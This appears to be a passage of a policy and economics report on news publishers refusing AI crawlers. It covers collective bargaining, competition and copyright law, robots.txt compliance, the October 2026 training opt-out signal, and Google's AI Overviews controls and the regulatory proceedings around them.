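BuzzStream found that 71% of the biggest British and American news sites refuse retrieval crawlers. If the same share of the publishers carrying a news fact refused, about ten of the 35 would still supply it. For commentary, only one or two of the 5.6 would. In practice more would remain, because smaller outlets refuse less often than large ones.

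The war was one of the most heavily covered stories of the year, which Mobius and colleagues say may have made the numbers unusually large. A council meeting that only one local reporter attended would not have 35 versions. On the other hand, the study counted only the pages that the search engine retrieved for these queries, so it missed any other outlets with the same facts. Several of the researchers, including Mobius, work at Microsoft, which buys articles for Copilot and gains if publishers think they are easy to replace. However, their main proposal is a way to pay publishers, and they report results that favour original reporting.

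An owner that looks only at an AI answer would overestimate its own importance. Among the pages retrieved for one query, 86.2% of the cited items seemed to come from a single publisher. Across all the pages in the study, only 27.2% did. A newspaper that is the only source a chatbot cites might conclude that the chatbot depends on it, even though many other outlets had the same fact and the search engine had not fetched them for that question.

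Much of the duplication comes from contracts between outlets. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many articles' copies fell outside it. A local paper that runs an Associated Press story can't withhold it by blocking crawlers, since hundreds of other papers may have printed it. The agency can't withhold it either unless its customers do too.

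In tests from December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found that Google's Gemini chatbot never cited 21 popular publishers that had refused Google-Extended, including The New York Times, the BBC and Reuters. Google's ordinary search had returned each of them for at least 20 of the same queries. Gemini still listed an average of 9.7 sources per answer, more than the 8.8 on Google's first page of results.

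The substitutes may have been slightly worse. When the researchers asked about American politicians, 15.0% of Gemini's sources that had a Media Bias/Fact Check rating were of questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% for ordinary search. Gemini also relied more than ordinary search on Fandom, a site of fan-written encyclopedias. The researchers didn't test whether the refusals caused these differences, and Gemini's sources differed from Google Search's for many other reasons. If the refusals did contribute, users got less reliable sources, and few would have noticed.

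### Bargaining together

If ten outlets can supply a fact, an AI developer loses access to it only when all ten refuse. In the first model, an owner who refuses alone does not change c, but a group that includes most of the substitutes raises c by refusing together. This is why Peyronnet recommends collective bargaining for smaller publishers.

The BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian and other British publishers founded the largest coalition in news, Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR). By October 2026, The New York Times, The Economist and the news agency AFP had joined, and SPUR had more than 80 members in over 20 countries (The Straits Times, *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*, 2026). In November, the owner of the Daily Mail took a seat on its board, alongside the Associated Press and Mediahuis (Owen, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of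 publishers taking on AI news scrapers*, 2026).

SPUR wants common standards for licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*), but members remain free to sign their own contracts. It doesn't sell anything for them or ask them to withhold content together. In its first technical standard, SPUR asks AI companies to record when they retrieve and cite news, and when they use it as evidence (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). These records would help publishers check a bill, but they wouldn't show how many other outlets had the same information, which determines how strongly a publisher can bargain.

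The RSL Collective offers AI companies a single licence, at one price, for all the content its members include. RSL, or Really Simple Licensing, is a format that websites can use to state their terms to crawlers. Members can opt out of licensing to a particular AI company. When the Reuters Institute interviewed the collective's co-founder Doug Leeds, it had about 1,500 media members, including The Guardian, the Associated Press and Reddit, but its licensing plan was not yet active. Yahoo's deal with the Internet Licensing Collective shows that at least one company is willing to buy a collective licence.

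Danish publishers have made the most complete attempt to negotiate collectively. Nearly the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through the Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation. The organisation has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the extracts they show in results, though it still disputes the final price with Google. When the Reuters Institute wrote about it, it had no deal with OpenAI or most other large AI companies, and no Danish news organisation had signed with OpenAI separately. Karen Rønde, the collective's chief executive, says that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained on Danish journalism but won't pay for it. The collective sued OpenAI in February 2026.

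The Danish case suggests that unity among publishers isn't enough by itself. The publishers involved control most Danish reporting, but a chatbot can still answer many questions in Danish from Wikipedia, government sites and the foreign press. OpenAI also already had the older articles. Denmark has about six million people, so OpenAI might lose less from a noticeably worse Danish ChatGPT than from setting a precedent of paying. The same unity in a large market would be a stronger test, but publishers haven't achieved it in one.

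A collective also has to divide the money, and the method affects who will join. One of three rules that Mobius and colleagues compared on the Iran war answers splits the payment for each cited item equally among all the publishers that carried it. Under this rule, established outlets with large newsrooms, a tenth of the publishers in the study, would get 42% of the money. Paying only the outlet that published first would raise their share to between 46% and 50%, depending on how the calculation treats missing publication times, but 35% of the contributing publishers would get nothing and would have no reason to join. They could then supply the AI developer outside the collective.

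The third rule pays publishers according to how much an answer depends on them. Two thirds of the money would go to publishers that were the only source of some item in the answer. This is close to what a publisher could win by bargaining alone, but a publisher's share can collapse as soon as one other outlet reports the same thing. The rule also pays more for material that others don't copy than for facts that many outlets thought worth repeating.

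### What competition law allows

The three creators in the earlier example would all be better off if they agreed to withhold their content. The two smaller ones would earn 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 0.2175 and 0.0725, and the largest would have no reason to share. But the smallest could raise its income from 0.1 to 0.132 by breaking the agreement, so the three would need some way to enforce it. Competition law generally forbids such agreements between competitors.

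In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing among competitors without asking whether it did harm, and they often treat competitors who agree to boycott a customer harshly. European Union law has similar bans. Publishers compete for readers and advertisers, so they would risk prosecution and lawsuits if they jointly set a price for AI companies or jointly refused to supply an AI company.

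Collective licences can still be lawful. In a 1979 case about music rights, the US Supreme Court declined to treat a blanket licence as automatically illegal price-fixing. Composers remained free to license their own songs separately, and no broadcaster could practically have negotiated with each of them. That ruling probably helps explain why SPUR and the RSL Collective leave members free to make their own deals. This freedom also weakens their bargaining position, because an AI developer can sign with a few members and ignore the rest.

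*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that the people and companies that produce information form joint ventures to pool data, negotiate licences and block AI training that hasn't been negotiated. To remove the legal risk, the two US competition authorities, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, would publish guidance saying that such ventures don't break antitrust law.

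The proposal addresses a real imbalance, since a few AI companies face thousands of owners. But an exempt group powerful enough to make OpenAI pay could charge the same price to a start-up that can't afford it, and the largest developers would then face less competition. Guidance from the authorities wouldn't bind a court if an AI developer sued, so a lasting exemption would need legislation.

A company needs no antitrust exemption to refuse AI developers on behalf of all the titles it owns. News Corp can lawfully negotiate for The Wall Street Journal, The Times and the New York Post together, an advantage that independent newspapers can't get without merging. But dozens of outlets carry a widely reported fact, and even a group that large owns only a few of them. It has more bargaining power over its exclusive reporting and commentary.

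## Whether a refusal can be enforced

A publisher can bargain over its exclusive reporting only if it can keep that reporting from an AI developer that hasn't paid. In the amended version of Peyronnet's comparison, a site gains from refusing only if refusal lowers the share of search income it loses to AI answers. If a developer ignores the refusal and keeps using the pages, that share doesn't fall, and refusing leaves the site worse off. An owner can try to prevent this with a technical barrier or the threat of a lawsuit.

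### How far AI crawlers obey robots.txt

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran the first large controlled test of whether bots obey robots.txt. They logged visits to 36 Duke University websites over 40 days in early 2025 and studied 130 bots that declared their names. On one busy site they installed three increasingly strict robots.txt files in turn, each for two weeks. The stricter the file, the less the bots obeyed it. Closing pages to a crawler is one of the strict rules, so owners who want to withhold content must rely on a kind of rule that bots obey less.

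Bots that gather data for search marketing complied with robots.txt most, and ordinary search engines' crawlers were among the least compliant. AI assistants and crawlers that collect AI data fell in between. AI search crawlers rarely requested robots.txt, but this finding may apply more to Apple than to OpenAI or Perplexity, because Kim and colleagues count Applebot as an AI search crawler. Applebot made about 118,000 visits, while neither OpenAI's nor Perplexity's search crawler was among the 20 most active bots. Some of the violations in the logs also came from impostors using a well-known crawler's name.

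In a smaller experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, seven AI bots visited a test site. The operators of six had promised to respect robots.txt, and their bots did. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored the file, and its operator, ByteDance, had made no such promise. The experiments suggest that a large developer's promise gives publishers some protection, but that robots.txt gives little protection against a company that hasn't made one. OpenAI has since withdrawn its promise for ChatGPT-User.

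A low share of requests for robots.txt is not evidence that crawlers ignore the file. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites a count by ScalePost, which sells AI visibility services. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests for the file, or an average of up to 1,000 per property per day, though under the robots.txt standard crawlers need to refresh their copy only about once a day.

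Developers that obey restrictions on AI crawlers now give up more text than they used to. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement for robots.txt, reports that these restrictions covered almost none of the text in major training collections in April 2023. A year later they covered over 5% of it, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Rivals that ignore the restrictions keep this text, so voluntary obedience probably gets harder to sustain as more sites refuse.

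### Why blocked sites still appear in AI answers

Sites that blocked Perplexity lost only about half of their visits from it, so it must have gone on linking to many of them. Grok 4 also cited the BBC often, although the BBC refuses AI crawlers. Owners may take such citations as proof that a developer broke the rules, but there are several innocent explanations:

- Another site has republished the text, as Fan and colleagues found with New York Times articles.
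- The AI system found the page through a search index that the site still allows. A search result contains a title, an address and often an extract, which can be enough for a citation.
- The model learned about the site from text that the developer collected before the refusal.
- The owner refused the wrong crawler. A site that disallows GPTBot but not OAI-SearchBot can still appear in ChatGPT's search answers.

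An owner can rule out some of these sources by checking whether a chatbot repeats recent, exclusive material. Suppose the dehumidifier reviewers refuse every AI crawler in May and publish a new noise measurement in June. If a chatbot repeats the measurement in July and no other site has carried it, old training data can't be the source. The server log may show whether the developer's own crawler fetched the page, although a search engine's extract could also have supplied the number.

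A refusal can work almost completely when the developer chooses to respect it, as Google did when Gemini left out all 21 popular publishers that had refused Google-Extended.

### Blocking by network companies

Some crawlers ignore an owner's refusal, so the owner has to block them at the server. Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, reports that Bay City News, a local news organisation in California, found a way to block bots that had ignored its refusal.

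Cloudflare can block crawlers for millions of sites because visitors' requests pass through its network first. It compares each request with what it knows about bots and with the site owner's settings, then either delivers the page or refuses. This works even if a crawler ignores robots.txt, as long as Cloudflare recognises the crawler. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, accusing the company of fetching pages from sites that had refused it. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

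Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked owners of newly added sites whether to admit AI crawlers, and it blocks the crawlers unless the owner agrees. Owners of older sites can turn on the block themselves. Cloudflare also offers a managed robots.txt file that disallows a list of AI crawlers, which owners can turn on with one click. In Liu's sample of about 202,000 sites that Google had shown in its results, 9,200 refused Google-Extended through this managed file, nearly two thirds of all the sites that refused it. Many refusals therefore come from a preset list and may be weak evidence of what the owner thinks of Gemini in particular.

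Easy blocking could still change the market. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, sharing spreads because the smallest creators gain by sharing first. With a default block, thousands of small sites instead refuse until their owners decide otherwise. This is close to the collective refusal that publishers have trouble organising, but it should be easier to defend under competition law than a boycott because each owner decides separately. It also gives Cloudflare, which earns money when owners and AI developers trade through it, a lot of influence over who can read the web.

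### The shared refusal signal of October 2026

The training opt-out that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 30 October 2026 makes a refusal easier to write but adds no way to enforce it. Our review site could refuse training on everything except its press page:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

In *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Sasson (2026) explains that Kelley's draft needs no new kind of line in the file, which matters because Google's software ignores lines it doesn't recognise. Sasson adds that no existing rule counts as the shared signal, not even an asterisk entry that refuses all unnamed crawlers. So a publisher that already admits only approved crawlers still has to add the new entry.

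The companies will not all treat the signal the same way:

| Company | Scope |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI training |
| OpenAI | "Foundational generative AI training" |
| Microsoft | AI training, with a separate setting for retrieval |
| Google | AI training, and Gemini's use of current pages unless the site has a separate rule |
| Meta | No commitment |

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls this effort voluntary and says the company's existing crawler controls will still apply. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's wording sounds narrower than the definition the IETF group is working on, which covers any process that changes a generative model's learned parameters. The difference could matter if OpenAI decides that later adjustments to a finished model aren't "foundational".

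Microsoft has gone further than the others. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that the company lets owners refuse training, retrieval or both while staying eligible for Bing's results. One option keeps a page available to Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but withholds it from the retrieval services that Microsoft sells to other businesses. Rijo reports that Microsoft's older page labels will stop limiting AI use on 1 March 2027, so owners who rely on them will have to switch.

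Meta's absence is a large gap, because its main crawler made about 12,800 visits in the Duke logs, ten times as many as GPTBot. The draft also does nothing about text the companies have already collected.

Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' coalition SPUR, objects that the draft treats training as allowed unless an owner opts out, and that the companies backed it before the IETF had finished its work. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents independent websites, called the signal "window dressing" because the companies haven't promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. Bannister's objection matters more for enforcement because, without that promise, a developer can honour the refusal at the owner's site and obtain the same page elsewhere. The signal states a preference about use, so the companies could apply it to copies from any source,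 which they can't do with a rule addressed to GPTBot.

### Fair use in the United States

As of December 2026, the US Supreme Court has not decided whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, and lower courts have reached different results on different facts. In February 2025 a Delaware judge rejected fair use in Thomson Reuters' suit against a company that had copied its material to build a rival product. That June, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but rejected the defence for books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Days later, another judge in the same court accepted Meta's defence for training on pirated books. Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) note in *Market Design for AI* that this judge stressed that the plaintiffs had made a weak factual case and that a better one might have won.

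Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement resulted from the piracy, so it is a poor guide to what an owner could win from a developer that copied openly available web pages. The New York Times' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft is closer to that situation, and both companies are still relying on fair use as a defence. The day OpenAI promised to honour the shared signal, it also published an article titled "Fair use benefits everyone". OpenAI seems willing to respect a refusal while maintaining that it has no legal duty to do so.

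Rulings about training on books don't settle whether retrieval is lawful. Courts weighing fair use consider the effect on the market for the original, which retrieval can harm more directly than training. But copyright protects wording, not facts. If the review site measures a dehumidifier at 41 decibels, a competitor may report that figure in its own words, although copying the whole page to extract it could still infringe.

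Ignoring robots.txt is not by itself illegal. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed an access control by ignoring the file. The judge reasoned that robots.txt is only a request to keep out and doesn't control access. A technical block is more likely to qualify as an access control, so it may help an owner in court as well as keep crawlers out.

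Suing is also impractical for most small sites. The dehumidifier reviewers, for example, have probably never registered a copyright in their reviews. American law requires owners of US works to register before suing, and they generally have to register before the copying starts to claim the fixed damages that make a small case worth bringing.

### The European opt-out

European Union law gives a refusal more force. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved its rights, and an owner who has properly done so can sue over the copying. The EU's AI Act treats training general-purpose models as a use this rule can cover. For material on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable.

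The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. According to Cooper, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, including most of the largest American and European developers, commit to following machine-readable preferences. This could give the October signal more weight in Europe than in the United States, since a company that publicly agreed to read the signal would struggle to claim it hadn't understood a refusal. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

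The opt-out doesn't cover copies that a developer lawfully made before the owner refused. An owner may also find it hard to prove that its pages were in a training set. Lawyers disagree about how far the rules apply to training done outside Europe, and about whether retrieval counts as text and data mining. If retrieval doesn't count, this exception wouldn't protect the developer, even if the owner never opted out.

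### Contract terms

An owner can set conditions in its terms of use, for example that crawlers may copy pages only to list them in search results. This condition would allow copying that brings visitors to the owner's site but forbid copying for uses that replace those visits.

A website that sues a crawler's operator for breaking its terms of use may have trouble showing that the operator agreed to them. Someone who opens an account accepts the terms by clicking, but fetching a public page doesn't require agreeing to anything. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its suit against Bright Data, a scraping company, because Meta's terms did not cover public data collected without logging in. That May another judge dismissed a similar suit by X, largely on the ground that a website can't use contract law to create its own version of copyright. These rulings give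 Reddit and other platforms a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to require logins.

Cloudflare's signals for search, AI input and training are meant to strengthen a site's conditions on how crawlers use its content by placing them in robots.txt, where crawler operators already look. The accompanying text also invokes the European reservation of rights. Mehri and colleagues note that Cloudflare announced it would add the signals to the robots.txt files it manages for customers, which would put them on many sites whose owners never wrote any terms for crawlers. It is uncertain whether an American court would treat the signals as a contract.

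Owners sometimes weaken their own case. An audit of 14,000 websites, which Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite, found that sites' written policies often didn't match their technical rules. If a site's terms forbid AI use but its robots.txt admits every AI crawler, a developer can reasonably argue that it followed the instructions meant for crawlers.

Contract terms can also work against owners. Meta planned new commercial terms that would let it crawl websites connected to its business accounts, and removed training from the listed uses after a backlash. Sam Quigley of the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, pointed out that the terms still didn't forbid training. A shop that advertises on Instagram could therefore have blocked Meta's crawler in robots.txt but still given it permission by accepting the terms.

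### What each legal outcome does to the price

Suppose that a newspaper's content would add $2 million a year to an AI developer's income, beyond what the developer could earn using other sources. The newspaper blocks crawlers, but half of that value still reaches the developer through copies on other sites. The most the developer would pay for a licence depends on the law:

| Legal position | What the developer loses without a licence | Highest fee |
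|---|---|---|
| Copying is lawful without permission | The half that the block protects | $1 million |
| Undecided, with a 25% chance of $2 million in damages | That half, plus $500,000 in expected damages | $1.5 million |
| Copying needs permission, and courts enforce this | Everything | $2 million |

In the first row, the fee depends entirely on how well the newspaper's technical block works. The fee would be zero if there were no block, but if a paywall kept everything in, the developer would pay up to $2 million whatever the courts decided. A legal right to refuse is therefore worth most to owners whose pages are open or widely copied.

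The undecided row is closest to the American position. This uncertainty helps explain why some developers pay for content that they say they could use for free. It also gives both sides a reason to settle early. A publisher that expects to win will hold out for more, but a ruling for the developers would lower the price for every owner at once to the level in the first row.

For the dehumidifier reviewers, whose content is so easy to replace, the highest fee is close to zero in every row.

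### Whether a stronger legal right would be enough

Farboodi and colleagues study this problem with a model in which even a perfectly enforced right fails to pay creators enough. Each of N creators produces content that gives an imperfect indication of the best answer to a question. A creator chooses its precision, k, and higher precision costs more. The creators' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 when their content is independent and close to 1 when it is nearly redundant. A single AI developer combines everything into an answer. When all the creators are alike, the precision of that answer is:

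K = Nk / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the developer can copy content for free, it pays creators nothing, and nobody produces any. If every creator has a full property right and bargaining costs nothing, the developer offers a price per unit of precision and the creators decide how much to supply. The answer's precision is then exactly half the level that would be best for society.

A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose that there are 10 creators and that precision k costs each of them k²/2. Each creator then supplies precision equal to the price:

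| Correlation (ρ) | Price the developer pays | Precision of the answer | Best precision for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The price collapses as the creators' content becomes more alike, because each creator who sells also sells part of what the others know. Farboodi and colleagues blame the shortfall on both this overlap and the developer's market power. But in this simple case, the market reaches half the best level even without overlap, so the shortfall comes entirely from the developer's power as the only buyer. Overlap lowers the best level as well as the market's, since ten nearly identical reviews are worth little more than one. Competition between AI developers might therefore narrow the gap without any change in copyright law.

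A second version of the model adds a bias or convention that some creators share more than others. Highly original creators cut their precision to almost half below the best level, while conventional ones hardly cut theirs. The low price does society less harm in the case of conventional creators, because very little of their effort was worth paying for.

In the model, creators can sell only to the AI developer, so free copying reduces production to nothing. Real newspapers also have subscribers, so free copying would cost them only part of their income, and they could turn down a very low offer. Farboodi and colleagues plan to add direct sales to readers. They describe parts of the analysis as preliminary, including their prediction that AI models will deteriorate as original creators leave.

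Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary that would license many creators' work together, as collecting societies do in music. It would set a minimum price and charge AI developers a low fee for volume and a high fixed fee for access. It would take a share of the income from popular material to pay a bonus for original work. Someone would have to measure originality, and the researchers recognise that members who make conventional work might be a majority and vote to abolish the bonus.

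American legal scholarship also offers a narrower proposal, a standard, non-exclusive licence as a fallback for content that owners would otherwise withdraw. It would leave fair use and private deals alone, and would apply only when three conditions hold:

- The content has demonstrable value for AI training.
- Withdrawing it is the owner's rational choice without payment.
- Voluntary licensing fails because negotiating costs too much or the parties can't agree.

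On this view, academic research, government publications and journalism from well-funded outlets need no help, because their owners have other reasons to keep publishing. The content at risk comes from specialist sites with little money that depend on visitors' attention. But 79% of the largest British and American news sites refuse a training crawler in robots.txt, a far higher share than among ordinary sites. The view and the counts can both be right if large publishers refuse access to AI developers while small ones stop publishing. The developer loses access in either case, so a licence meant to preserve access would have to account for large publishers' refusals too.

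The first condition would exclude a lot of content. Removing every site that refuses AI crawlers made no measurable difference to Fan and colleagues' models on general tests, though it did in medicine. A medical publisher with poor finances could therefore qualify more easily than the dehumidifier reviewers. The reviewers meet the second condition, but they would have trouble showing that a model needs their tests when it can train on eleven others. In addition, the licence addresses training, but the reviewers lose most of their visits to answers that draw on current pages.

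## Refusing Google's AI without leaving Google Search

An owner can refuse OpenAI or Perplexity and lose only the visits those companies send. Refusing Google's AI was much harder until August 2026, because the crawler that copies pages for Google Search also supplies AI Overviews. To keep its text out of the AI answers, a site had to leave Google Search or give up the snippets under its links, which bring in many of its readers.

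### How the tie reverses the choice

Suppose a site had 1,000 visits a day before AI Overviews, 400 of them from Google, and AI Overviews then cut those 400 by a third.

| | Visits from Google | All visits |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI Overviews | 400 | 1,000 |
| Site stays in Google Search | 267 | 867 |
| Site leaves Google Search | 0 | 600 |

The site loses 13% of its visits if it stays in Google Search and 40% if it leaves, so it stays. It would stay even if AI Overviews took nine tenths of its Google visits, because the remaining 40 visits would be better than none. The same site might refuse ChatGPT, which perhaps sends it five visits a day, while still admitting Google, which does it more harm.

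Publishers were already cautious about refusing Google in 2023. In the Reuters Institute's count that year, only 36% of the top American news sites refused Google-Extended, less than half the share that refused OpenAI's crawlers. Across the ten countries in the count, 97% of the sites that refused Google's AI also refused OpenAI's, so few owners singled out Google.

### What each Google control covers

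Google-Extended covered less than many owners assumed. In 2025, testimony in a trial over remedies for Google's search monopoly showed that AI Overviews used content from sites that had blocked Google-Extended. Google explained that the block applied to its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and that AI Overviews belonged to the search division.

On 31 August 2026 Google gave owners worldwide the separate setting for AI answers that it had been testing since June. It is in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. These were the main controls in December 2026:

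| Control | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Effect on ordinary results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended, in robots.txt | Training of Google's AI models, and the Gemini chatbot's use of current pages | Use of current pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode | None, according to Google |
| "nosnippet" label on a page | Use of the page's text in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training | The link loses its extract |
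| Search generative AI setting | Links and content in AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles | Training | None, according to Google |

An owner who wants to refuse both training and AI answers therefore needs two controls. A fourth option, the "noindex" label, removes a page from Google Search. The "nosnippet" label is a poor substitute for the new setting because links without extracts bring far fewer visits.

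According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, every site is included unless its owner opts out. A folder follows the site-wide choice unless the owner sets a different one for it. Our review site could exclude its folder of raw measurements and leave its reviews in. Google may still use excluded pages to improve Search in general, for example to help its systems understand the language of queries.

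The setting doesn't let an owner stay in AI Overviews and leave AI Mode. Abu-Fadel reported that Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, complained that publishers have to leave all of these features or none. AI Mode is the more complete substitute for visiting a site, so some owners would probably leave only AI Mode if they could.

### The argument that the tie was an abuse

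Madhavi Singh of Yale and her colleague Fiona Scott Morton, a former chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, make the fullest legal case against the tie in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*. They argue that Google's monopoly over search also makes it a monopsonist, a buyer so powerful that sellers have to accept its terms. Publishers supply the pages Google indexes, and Google sends them visitors in return. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had held more than 80% of the search market since at least 2009, so a publisher that dislikes Google's terms has no comparable buyer to turn to.

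They then argue that Google used this power to change the original exchange, so that publishers who want to be listed in search must also let Google use the same pages in AI products that keep readers on Google. In antitrust terms this is tying. Tying usually means that a seller with power over one product forces customers to take another, whereas here publishers have to grant an extra right to stay listed. Singh and Scott Morton conclude that this violates Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bans monopolisation.

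Their strongest evidence is that Google considered giving publishers more control. Documents from the antitrust trial list several options, including one that let publishers refuse AI training while staying fully indexed and another that let them allow training but keep their content out of AI Overviews. Google chose none of these options and decided to update its policy without a public announcement. This makes it hard for Google to argue that it could not separate search from AI answers, as its new setting has since done.

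Honouring refusals would have removed about 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in a Google training collection. This doesn't establish that half of publishers had opted out, as they infer, because a minority of very large sites could account for half the text. The collection was also probably only part of Google's training text, since Fan and colleagues used ten times as many tokens for a small academic project.

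The tie also gives Google an advantage over other AI developers. OpenAI has to negotiate with a publisher that blocks its crawlers, whereas Google could get the same articles through search without paying. Singh and Scott Morton think this explains why Google had signed relatively few licences, with Reddit and Stack Overflow as exceptions.

Google can answer that AI Overviews are a search feature like any other. Search engines have always decided how to present results, and courts are wary of punishing a company for redesigning its own product. Publishers would then have to show that the AI use was a separate demand, not just a new way of displaying results. The new setting also helps Google because it ended the tie for AI answers, at least formally. Publishers could still sue over past losses, but to get an order ending the tie, they would have to show that it is still in force.

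### Google's defence

Google denies that AI answers have harmed the web as a whole. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, it reported that total clicks from search to websites had been "relatively stable" year over year, and that it was sending slightly more clicks after which users don't quickly return to search. It also said that third-party reports of steep declines often relied on flawed methods.

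A stable total number of clicks doesn't show that AI answers are harmless, because clicks might have grown without them. The total also covers every kind of website, so gains for shops could have offset losses for newspapers. Google gave no breakdown that would let outsiders check. Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment directly tested the claims about more searching and better clicks and supported neither.

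Google's other defence is that owners already have enough control. It announced the new setting as part of a long series of tools that included snippet limits and Google-Extended. That argument was weak before August 2026, because no tool removed a site from AI Overviews without unacceptable drawbacks. As late as June, Brookings correctly said that owners couldn't opt out without harming their visibility in search. The argument is much stronger now, and the remaining dispute is mainly about whether refusing helps owners.

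### Where the official proceedings stand

The UK has gone furthest. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for how the company behaves. It proposed rules on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) has three parts:

- **Control.** Owners must be able to withhold pages they supply for search from Google's generative AI, both inside and outside search, and for both training and retrieval. Google may not push a site down the results, or display it differently there, for using the control.
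- **Information.** Google must explain how it uses publishers' content in AI and give them detailed figures on how users respond to it.
- **Attribution.** Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach them.

Publishers persuaded the CMA to extend its proposed rules to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on selected material. Several had warned that Google could fine-tune its search model on their articles instead of retrieving them. The final rules cover both fine-tuning and retrieval.

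Many of them also wanted separate controls for training, fine-tuning and retrieval, and several wanted one for each AI feature, but the CMA saw no convincing case for these at this stage. It also considered making Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, which would have let owners enforce a refusal themselves by blocking the AI crawler. It chose controls that Google operates instead, so owners and the CMA have to check that Google honours them.

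The main deadline was 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer control over individual pages, because it told the CMA this was feasible but would take nine months, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of publishers' content for AI breaks EU competition law. EU law also prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair prices or conditions, so the Commission might succeed without proving a tie. US law has no equivalent ban on unfair prices alone.

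The Commission has since asked publishers whether Google's new setting is adequate, with answers due by 28 August 2026. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that the replies may decide whether the Commission accepts the setting as a solution. But Google didn't make the setting available worldwide until three days after the deadline, so most publishers had to judge it without having used it.

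French publishers have filed more complaints since AI Overviews reached France on 22 July 2026. French daily newspapers complained to the national competition authority in August, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). In October five publishers' groups complained to the Commission, adding evidence from the French launch to its ongoing investigation. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its global annual revenue, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026).

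In the United States, companies have brought the cases, and Singh and Scott Morton observed that regulators had not acted. Chegg, an online education company, sued Google under Section 2 in February 2025, and Penske Media did the same that September. Both filed in the federal court in Washington that had ruled against Google on search, which may make Google's monopoly easier to prove. They would still have to prove that the tie was unlawful.

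### Why one site gains little by opting out

When a site uses the new setting, Google removes its links from the AI answer but usually still shows the answer. Google warns site owners that content from other sites will still be available and may look similar to theirs.

In the earlier example, the site has 267 visits a day from Google after AI Overviews. Suppose that 8% of them, or 21, come through links inside the AI answers, the share that Agarwal and Sen found for clicks in general. Opting out loses those 21 visits, so the site gains overall only if it wins back more than 21 of the 133 visits it lost to AI Overviews, or about 16%. If it wins back only a tenth, it loses eight visits a day overall.

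For *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) opted his own site about search marketing out of Google's AI answers for 28 days. The site had been appearing in them 500 to 1,000 times a day, and it vanished from them within an hour. By comparing total clicks during the test with those before and after, Shepard estimated that users had clicked the site's AI links in 0.9% of these appearances. Those five to nine clicks a day made up about 21% of the site's clicks from Google.

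Clicks on the site's ordinary results also fell by around 2.3%. Shepard thinks people are more likely to click one of a site's links when they see the site twice on the page. The fall was less than one click a day and could easily be chance, but the test found no sign that the site regained visits. Shepard confirmed to Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, that AI Overviews still appeared for the same searches, but without the site.

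This was one small site with no comparison site, and Shepard had optimised it to win AI citations, so it probably had more to lose than most sites. If 21% of visits from Google really come through AI links, the site in the example would have to recover 42% of what it lost to make opting out worthwhile.

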